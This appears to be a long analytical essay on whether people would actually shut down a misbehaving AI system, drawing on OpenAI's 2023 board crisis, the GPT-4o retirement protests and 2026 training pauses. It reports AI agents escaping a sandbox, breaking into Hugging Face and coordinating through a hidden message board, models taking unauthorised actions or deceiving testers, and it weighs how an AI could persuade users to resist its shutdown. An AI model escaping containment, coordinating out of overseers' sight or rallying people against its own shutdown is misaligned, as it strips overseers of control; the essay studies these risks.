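Almost every board dispute discussed so far was about who should hold a job, but two writers took OpenAI's as evidence about whether people would let an AI system be turned off. A common answer to the worry that an AI system might become dangerous is that its owners could always turn it off. In November 2023, before it was clear that Altman would return, a blogger called Roko replied to that answer in a short post, *Why can't you just turn it off?* He wrote that OpenAI's board had tried to "turn off" the company's push towards smarter-than-human AI by dismissing Altman, and that it had backed down once the staff rallied behind Altman. He concluded that people would not want to turn AI off.

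Steve Newman made the case at more length in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, which he published on his blog Second Thoughts after Altman's return. He asked whether anyone would press the off switch at all, setting aside the problem that a powerful system might first disable it or copy itself elsewhere.

### The argument

Put together, the two posts make an argument like this:

1. Somebody with formal authority has to decide to stop an AI system.
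2. Stopping it imposes large, visible costs on people who can hurt whoever decides.
3. The benefit is diffuse and hard to prove.
4. In November 2023 a board in that position reversed itself within days.
5. So even if the off switch works, the people in charge may never use it, or may use it and then have to undo it.

Even an AI system that had no goals of its own and did nothing to win support would have defenders if enough people earned money from it or relied on it.

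Opposition can stop a shutdown even when the benefits exceed the costs, because the costs may fall on a few people while the benefits are spread across many. Suppose, for example, that shutting down a system would cost 1,000 employees $1 million each in lost shares and spare the world an expected $5 billion of damage. The benefit is five times the cost, but shared among 8 billion people it comes to about 60 cents each. Nobody will protest over that amount, but the employees would lose enough to fight the shutdown. Newman pointed out that in OpenAI's case, senior employees were about to receive multimillion-dollar payouts from the share sale.

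He also expected overseers to wait too long, because one more day of analysis always sounds reasonable. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch considerably. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

An AI system may also have no single off switch. GPT-4 ran in several OpenAI services and in data centres around the world, and Microsoft ran its own copies, so an engineer who found that it had "gone rogue" would have needed another company's help to stop it. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because Twitter users had learned to make it post objectionable things, then accidentally switched it back on a week later.

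Newman claims less than Roko. He thinks we might not press the button, and one reversal is enough to show this could happen. Roko says that "you cannot just turn it off", which would be true only if reversals were more or less the norm. Roko admits that OpenAI is a single example but sees it as part of a pattern, citing Britain's decision not to regulate AI in the short term and lobbying by EU countries to exempt the largest general-purpose models from regulation. But those governments were declining to make rules, and nobody had made them undo a decision to stop something.

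### Whether the dismissal resembled a shutdown

Several readers told Roko that he had misdescribed the event. One wrote that people who ask about turning AI off mean the system itself, and that the board had tried to turn off "the AI company, not the AI". But the board did not want to turn off the company either. It meant the company to carry on under someone else, and WilmerHale later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Newman knew that safety might not have been the issue, and quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who had interviewed people on both sides and called it "a pure fight over control".

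Newman can reply that the staff and investors stood to lose money whatever the board's motive, so they would also have resisted a safety shutdown. That is only partly right, because people also respond to the reason they are given. Some who would fight to keep a popular boss would accept the withdrawal of a dangerous product.

The precedent closely fits a shutdown that the chief executive opposes, because the board would then have to replace him, as OpenAI's directors tried and failed to do in November 2023. Had Altman refused a shutdown order then, the directors would probably have ended up in the same fight, though with a better explanation for firing him. If the chief executive agrees with the board, it doesn't have to replace anyone, and the precedent is much less relevant.

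An AI system that has been shut down also can't hire lawyers or negotiate as Altman did, so somebody else would have to organise its defence. (The next section covers whether a system could win people over while it is still running.) But far more people can depend on a system than on any executive. Newman suggests that shutting down an AI integrated into the world economy might be like shutting off the Internet.

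Finally, a board can stop a system gradually, which it cannot do with a chief executive. It can pause training, withhold a release or cut off one group of customers, and each of these will provoke less resistance than a full shutdown.

### Whether evidence of danger would help

One of Newman's readers told him that he had it backwards. People first assumed that Altman must have done something bad, the reader wrote, and turned on the board only when no reason appeared. The reader concluded that switching off an AI would work, "but you better have an actual reason to do it". One of Roko's commenters similarly thought that showing the employees proof of serious wrongdoing might have changed the outcome.

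This is the strongest objection. But people are usually dismissed for something they have already done, while the reason for stopping an AI system is often a prediction. If a board stops the system in time, it prevents the harm that would have best proved it right. Newman points out that if NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, no explosion would have shown that launching in cold weather was dangerous.

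Roko answers the objection in a footnote, where he writes that people may not take the threat seriously early on, and may later take it seriously but find the AI too powerful to switch off. This works only if there is no period in between when people are worried and can still switch the AI off, and he gives no evidence for that. A commenter argued that overseers would be quicker to switch off a system if a similar one had already killed people, which is a reason to expect such a period. The question is whether AI systems will do something alarming but survivable, as some did in 2026, before they do something worse.

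### What an exodus would have done

Losing the staff who do dangerous work may not be a defeat for a board that wants to stop that work. Another of Roko's commenters observed that the people most likely to quit would be the ones driving the risky behaviour. They might start again elsewhere, but that would slow them down a bit, and they would certainly have continued if the board had done nothing.

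How much leaving slowed the staff would have depended on where they went. A new company would have had to find money and computers first. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the delay might have been short, and the staff would no longer have been overseen by the one board with a duty to stop them. One pessimistic commenter thought OpenAI's board could lose whether it gave in to investors or everyone followed Altman to a venture with "no more meaningful checks".

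The objection is stronger if the board only wants to stop one system. Even with hardly any staff, OpenAI could have deleted a model that nobody else held, though not GPT-4, because Microsoft had that too.

### A chief executive who wanted to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think a chief executive would fare no better than the board did. In an online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they write that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI tomorrow, OpenAI and Microsoft would oppose him and "might well replace him with someone who prefers to keep the money flowing".

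They offer no example, but the claim is plausible for a case that extreme. Few investors would do nothing while a chief executive closed a company they had put billions into. But if the board disagreed with Altman and dismissed him, it would be using its own formal authority. It would be overridden only if it supported the shutdown and others forced it to give way.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that if OpenAI did close, another company or country would build the dangerous system instead. Anyone inside OpenAI who believes this has a respectable reason to resist a shutdown, since they would lose their work and protect nobody. Rosie Campbell reasoned similarly when she signed the staff letter to keep her colleagues out of Microsoft. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a globally coordinated halt on which AI companies have no vote.

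### The users who got GPT-4o back

ChatGPT users provided a more direct test in August 2025, because this time OpenAI had withdrawn an AI system. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

The protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people liked the model, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025), and by 10 August he had promised to bring it back. He announced its return on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o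 access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). All paying users could now choose it without changing a setting, VentureBeat reported, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

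Lai argues that people's individual grievances turned into a collective protest because OpenAI had taken away their choice. Rights came up in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 14.9 per cent of the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody who complains that a company took away a choice is already close to claiming a right to it, so the two kinds of language would tend to appear together anyway. Lai describes the link as an association and doesn't claim to have shown causation.

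The episode supports Roko and Newman in an important respect. People defended an AI system because its warm manner had won them over, without any plan on the system's part. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because it leads users to oppose a model's retirement. According to Wu, OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. By bringing back GPT-4o, it restored a model that it considered worse in at least one respect that matters for safety.

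But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to replace an old product with a new one, not as an emergency measure. It gained little by refusing to offer both, so modest pressure was enough to change its mind. A company that believed a model was about to cause serious harm would have much more reason to resist. The decision was also management's, and there is no sign that the board was involved in reversing it.

### The users who lost it again

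On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users planned street protests at its San Francisco headquarters and in other cities, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that two weeks was not the notice Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company retired the model on schedule.

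The campaign to keep GPT-4o was more active than the earlier one, which had succeeded. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the model's retirement. But OpenAI had less to lose this time. It said it had used the earlier complaints to improve the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

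That percentage probably understates the model's popularity. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so if the percentage was of all users, most of them could not have chosen it. Still, many of the people who in August had wanted the model back had evidently moved on. Those who remained were committed, posting about ten times each on average. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them were trying to build their own versions before it disappeared.

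Wu also found that, among protesters' posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. These figures are provisional because a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts, and Wu has not finished checking the classifications.

OpenAI still let developers use GPT-4o in their own software. Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew the most recent version from developers on 17 February but kept one from November 2024. So the protesters lost a product they loved, but that doesn't show that OpenAI could have resisted pressure from everyone who depended on the model, including businesses.

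Users and staff sometimes press for a system to be stopped. In April 2025, after users complained, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal* reported that employee unrest and an online backlash led OpenAI to pause the supply of its AI to US intelligence agencies. Newman's argument assumes that the people who can hurt the decision-maker will oppose a stop, but whether they do depends on the system and on what they have heard about it.

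### The stops of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a sealed-off computing environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff later said that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand, using a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

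By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the break-in, and restricted its own researchers' access to it. OpenAI had therefore shut down a misbehaving AI, which Newman doubted anyone would do. But this shutdown was about as easy as one can be, since OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype and no customers depended on it.

OpenAI then slowed work on more valuable models. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, meaning roughly that Astra might be able to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*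 (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Fortune (2026) reported, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It now said it needed time to add real-time monitoring and make its sandboxes harder to escape.

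In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

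During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that it sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

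### Why these stops met so little resistance

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stopping, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at trillion-dollar valuations. Yet staff, investors and customers do not seem to have made any organised attempt to reverse the stops.

One reason is that the evidence was much better than in November 2023. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and anyone could understand why that was a problem. This counts against Roko's footnote, because people took the danger seriously while they could still switch the systems off. It also supports the reader who told Newman that a shutdown would work if there was a reason for it.

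Many people in the industry already wanted to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the leading AI companies had backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and that researchers across the industry were worried by the recent incidents. An engineer who shares that worry has no reason to threaten to resign over a two-week pause.

The stops also took very little away from anyone outside the companies. The public had never used the research prototype or GPT-6.1 Astra, and could keep using the models already on sale while training was paused. But GPT-4o's defenders were losing something they used every day. Withholding a system is probably much easier than withdrawing one after release, which is a good argument for making the hard decisions before then.

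Newman's worry about delay looks better supported. In its technical report on the July break-in, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The shutdown came after the models had attacked another company, and it might have been too late if they had been more capable.

Management appears to have chosen all of these stops itself. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's long explanation of the August pause does not mention the board. Management also decided when it had done enough to start again.

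Altman paused training twice in two months and kept his job, so a chief executive can evidently stop some things without being replaced. But nobody had to force him to pause, whereas in 2023 the directors and the chief executive were on opposite sides. A comparable test would be for the committee to order OpenAI, over Altman's objections, to withdraw GPT-6 Astra from paying customers because of a harm that had not yet happened.

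## Whether an AI system could itself turn people against its overseers

GPT-4o did nothing to organise the users who campaigned for it in 2025. The case for concern is stronger if a more capable system would organise its users. Altman had ordinary powers of persuasion and very good connections, and within five days he and his allies got OpenAI's board to reverse his dismissal, even though the board had full legal authority over the decision. An AI system that persuades better than any person, and can talk to millions of people at once, might also be able to get its overseers to reverse a decision.

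To turn people against its overseers, an AI system would need a motive for opposing them, skill at persuasion, and the ability to reach enough people and hold their attention. Those people would also need to be able to impose consequences on the board if it went ahead. OpenAI's directors would probably worry less about a chatbot that turned ten million non-paying users against them than about one that turned 300 of the company's engineers against them.

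An older debate was about whether a confined AI that could only exchange text with one human gatekeeper could persuade them to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI in several role-plays in the early 2000s and reported winning some, but did not publish the conversations.

We know least about motive. In all the persuasion experiments below, researchers told the model what to argue for, so the results show what a system can do when somebody wants it to. A system might still oppose a shutdown without caring about its own survival, because it can't finish a task once someone has switched it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that was trying to finish a task under unusually permissive test conditions and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to approve its code. The maintainer refused. The motive could also come from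 a person, such as an investor who has a chatbot argue his side against the board.

### AI against debate champions

The best evidence on persuasive skill comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study, which the UK AI Security Institute supported, consisted of four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a policy proposal for Britain from 0 to 100, chatted about it for roughly 14 minutes with a human or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

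The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

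| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | How much further AI moved people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans.

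Training the humans did not help much. Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by about four points.

The AI's advantage came mainly from writing more and writing it faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted their persuasiveness very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants could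 hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

These were conversations between strangers about public policy, which many people have not thought about in detail. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, were deciding whether to back a boss they knew, and they could discuss it with colleagues. The researchers accept that the AI may not be more persuasive than people the audience already trusts.

### How far the skill might grow

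*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes a model persuasive. In the study, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than a point.

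Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would gain about three points, which is less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. This is some evidence against the idea that a superhuman AI could talk people into anything. However, the estimate is an extrapolation from models available in early 2025, and a much more capable system might find methods of persuasion that those models did not use.

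Later training can also make a small model persuasive. The researchers took a model small enough for many people to run themselves and had a second model choose its best reply at each turn. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. If that is typical, a board that wants to stop a persuasive system can use another persuasive model to help argue its own case, which could have helped OpenAI's directors, who gave only one sentence of explanation.

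But a board that cares about the truth would be at a disadvantage. When the researchers combined everything that made the models more persuasive, the models got about 30 per cent of their claims wrong, compared with 16 per cent on average. A director who checks the claims before publishing them will publish fewer of them and take longer to do it.

### From opinions to actions

A poor opinion of a board puts no pressure on it unless people act on that opinion. The fourth experiment in the debaters study tested whether AI could get people to act by giving away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to one of 18 canvassers gave less than 7 pence more, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years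 raising money for the charity.

AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

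A rise of 19.7 points among OpenAI's 770 or so employees would be about 150 extra signatures. Under the threshold model, 150 early signatures could bring in hundreds more. But this calculation probably overstates the AI's influence, because signing a petition about pigs takes a minute and risks nothing, while the letter at OpenAI was a threat to resign. The donors were also giving away at most £1 they had just received, so neither experiment shows what an AI can do when people have to risk or give up a lot.

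The AI systems that are best at winning arguments also may not be the best at getting people to act. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts was among the best for changing minds and the worst for getting people to sign. An AI that beats a debating champion might therefore be a mediocre organiser, and a staff revolt depends at least as much on organising as on argument.

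### What fades and what nobody has measured

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the debaters study again in September 2026, typically ten months after they had talked. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new £1 donation test, about four and a half months after the first, found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

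Because the persuasive effect fades, an AI trying to turn public opinion against its overseers over several years would have to keep talking to people, and the researchers have not tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The fading hardly matters in a crisis. OpenAI's board held out for less than five days, so an effect that lasted a week would have been enough.

None of these experiments measured collective action against an institution, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Each participant talked to a single persuader and then decided alone, without having to guess what several hundred colleagues would do. No opponent answered the AI's claims, whereas the board, journalists and sceptical colleagues would all do so in a real dispute.

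People with firm loyalties may also be harder to persuade. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris talked to likely Trump voters for about six minutes and moved them 3.9 points towards her. That is much smaller than the 13-point shift on policy proposals, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

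### Reach and attention

An AI system could probably reach people more easily than it could hold their attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but the participants in these experiments were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would otherwise sit through a long, fact-filled conversation about politics.

That doubt applies more to a campaign that messages strangers than to a chatbot people already use every day. GPT-4o's most devoted users were paying for its companionship. If such a chatbot began to criticise its maker's board, many users would listen willingly, including some who already confided in it.

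But a company can change its chatbot's instructions or take it offline, which OpenAI's board could not do to Altman. If a chatbot tried to win over a million users, any of them could also publish a screenshot of the attempt. Most people would have expected Altman to campaign for his job, but a chatbot campaigning for its own survival would be alarming, and might well be the directors' best reason to switch it off.

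A system might not need to persuade millions of people if it could win over the few who judge it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the concern that an AI with the wrong aims could sway the people who audit it. Part-time directors face the same risk if they come to rely on AI-written reports, since a busy reader can't check 37 claims. If a system talked directors out of ordering a shutdown, however, that would not be an override, because outsiders would have no decision to reverse.

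### Invented public support

An AI system could also try to make a board believe that people supported the system when they didn't. People have misled public agencies about public support in this way for years, with little help from AI.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that federal agencies have to consider public comments when they make rules. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and an investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

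Fake comments came from both supporters and opponents of the repeal. Large broadband companies that wanted the repeal spent more than $4 million on firms that produced 8.5 million fake comments, or roughly 50 cents each, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The investigators found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that about 7.7 million fakes apparently came from a single college student in California who opposed the repeal.

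If one student could do that in 2017, fabricating support was already easy, and AI mostly makes the fakes harder to detect by wording each message differently. It is unclear whether the fakes achieved anything, because the FCC's chairman already wanted to repeal the rules and would probably have done so even if nobody had written to him.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted seven to five to reject rules that would have phased down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, which may have affected the vote. Most proposals attract fewer than ten comments. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigners.

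The case is not good evidence about AI. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, although an adviser at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, doubts the denial. The emails do show how hard it is for an institution to check who is writing to it. The agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five. Two had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. Another email thanked the head of the agency for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted.

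People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a slight influence could have mattered. But the members had other reasons to vote no. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that members worried about the cost to property owners and the strain on the electricity grid.

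Fake supporters are most useful against an agency that counts comments to find out what the public thinks. They would have been much less useful against OpenAI's board, which gave way to a letter from employees threatening to resign, because the company could check the signatures against its payroll. Fake support could still do harm indirectly if it led real employees to take a side because they believed most of their colleagues had.

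### What Altman had besides persuasion

Altman was certainly popular, but much of his success came from advantages that a more persuasive speaker would not automatically have. He had run OpenAI for years, he had well-connected friends, and Microsoft offered his colleagues jobs. These advantages weaken the argument from his case to AI, which depends on his having won because he was persuasive.

Altman also didn't have to win an argument with Murati or Sutskever, who gave way because they feared for the company. He would probably have done worse if he had been twice as eloquent but unable to offer anybody a job.

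An AI system can't offer an engineer a salary or withdraw from a share sale, so somebody else has to do these things for it.

### Allies who already agree

A defender of the argument can reply that the system doesn't need money, lawyers or a seat at the negotiations if it has human allies who have them. It would not have to create those allies, because many people already earn money from it, rely on it or are fond of it.

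The petition experiments give this reply some support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already back a petition, but the signatures it produced came mostly from people who did. The analysis was exploratory and signing took little effort, but the result suggests that it would be easier for an AI to get sympathisers to act than to convert the board's supporters.

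The company's own managers could be among the allies. In 2023 Altman had to phone people, but a chief executive in a similar fight today could use the company's chatbot to make his case to its users. Whoever controls a model can decide which positions it will argue for, and during a dispute management is more likely than the board to have that control.

The reply deals with the problem that an AI has nothing to withhold, but it also gives the AI a smaller role. An investor with $10 billion at stake and employees with shares can work out for themselves that a shutdown would be expensive. They would resist for their own reasons, as Roko and Newman expected, and the board would be in much the same trouble if the AI had said nothing.

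Persuasion would make more difference among customers, who may be sympathetic but are normally too scattered to act together. A chatbot they all use could ask them all on the same day to cancel their subscriptions unless the board backed down. Nobody knows whether enough of them would cancel, since nobody has run an experiment in which an AI tries to coordinate a boycott.

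## When outsiders are right to overrule a board

Boards make bad decisions, and the people who resist them sometimes know better. When the University of Virginia's board reinstated the university's president, the board leader who had helped to force her out apologised. It would be odd to call that reversal a failure of oversight. OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because its directors had a good claim to decide without outside interference but did almost nothing to justify their decision.

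### The case for letting the directors decide

OpenAI's founders designed the board to resist people with money at stake, so an objection from investors or staff is weak evidence that the board has made a mistake. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a dismissal is as likely to be wrong as right. If investors would protest after 90 per cent of both wrong and right dismissals, because both cost them money, their protest should not change her estimate. If the staff would revolt after 90 per cent of wrong dismissals and 60 per cent of right ones, a revolt should raise her estimate that the board was wrong from 50 to 60 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.75). These numbers are invented, but they show why even a nearly unanimous revolt may be little help in judging whether a board was right.

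The directors also knew things that most of the staff did not. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the New Yorker's account of a tense call after the dismissal, in which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this, and someone who had just been fired might say it without meaning to confess anything. Still, a director who heard it would have had reason to discount the staff's faith in him.

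Toner told Decoder, a podcast from The Verge, in November 2026 that she would certainly vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She was defending her own vote, so her confidence is not much evidence that it was right. She repeated in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster, that the board had not been getting the information it needed, so it had less of an advantage over outsiders than its defenders suppose.

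### The case against the directors

Four people made the decision and gave the public one sentence of explanation. The board chose its own members, so nobody outside it could vote them out.

While the staff revolt was still going on, the policy institute Chatham House published *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023). The institute complained that humanity has no say over AI because "a tiny cadre of technology leaders, billion-dollar companies and venture capitalists" controls it while public oversight lags behind. Chatham House had some connection with OpenAI, which had supported a three-month research project there on making AI more democratic.

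The complaint that the board was undemocratic applies to both sides. Microsoft, a few investment funds and several hundred well-paid engineers defeated the four directors, and they were no more accountable to the public than the directors were. The complaint is a reason to want more public control over AI companies, but not a reason to prefer the staff's judgement to the board's.

OpenAI's board lacked checks that apply to judges and central bankers, whom we often trust more because they don't face elections. Elected politicians usually have a part in appointing them, and they normally publish their reasons. Judges also hear both sides before they decide. OpenAI's directors had no such appointment, gave almost no reasons and did not hear Altman first. Toner and McCauley later complained in The Economist that OpenAI had not made the WilmerHale report available to "employees, the press or the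 public", as Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* recounts. The complaint was fair, but in November 2023 employees, the press and the public could have said much the same about the directors' own evidence.

Toner herself told Decoder that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that involve more people and more points of view. Four people who choose their own successors don't seem like enough, and she doesn't seem to think they are. She told SRF that hardly anyone controls the AI companies at present, and that they should disclose how they make decisions and let independent auditors check their claims.

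### The campaign to keep the nonprofit in control

Outsiders soon had a chance to press for more oversight rather than less. In 2024 OpenAI revealed a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It had also reportedly planned to remove the cap on investors' returns.

The plan was itself partly a response to pressure. OpenAI said in a court filing that investors had insisted on conditions that would let them out of some funding commitments, or take their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. As in 2023, the investors relied on what they could withhold, but this time the board went along with them.

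But the board could not easily give up control of a charity's main asset if the state attorneys general objected. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it keeps its assets, the attorney general can enforce a charity's duties on the public's behalf. Campaigners, including the consumer-rights charity Public Citizen, therefore wrote to Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit's formal rights.

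The best-known letter was Not for Private Gain (2025), which more than 30 people signed that April. The signers included ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and several law professors. They sent the 25-page letter to the attorneys general before publishing it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. Fortune reported that they also sent it to OpenAI's nonprofit board.

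The signatories argued that building artificial general intelligence is only one way of pursuing OpenAI's charitable purpose. They cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which a Delaware court held that those who run a corporation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance it, and that any action that clearly threatens that purpose is outside the corporation's legal powers. They argued that giving up control of OpenAI would be such an action, because no sum of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence over the technology as it already had. They compared it to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

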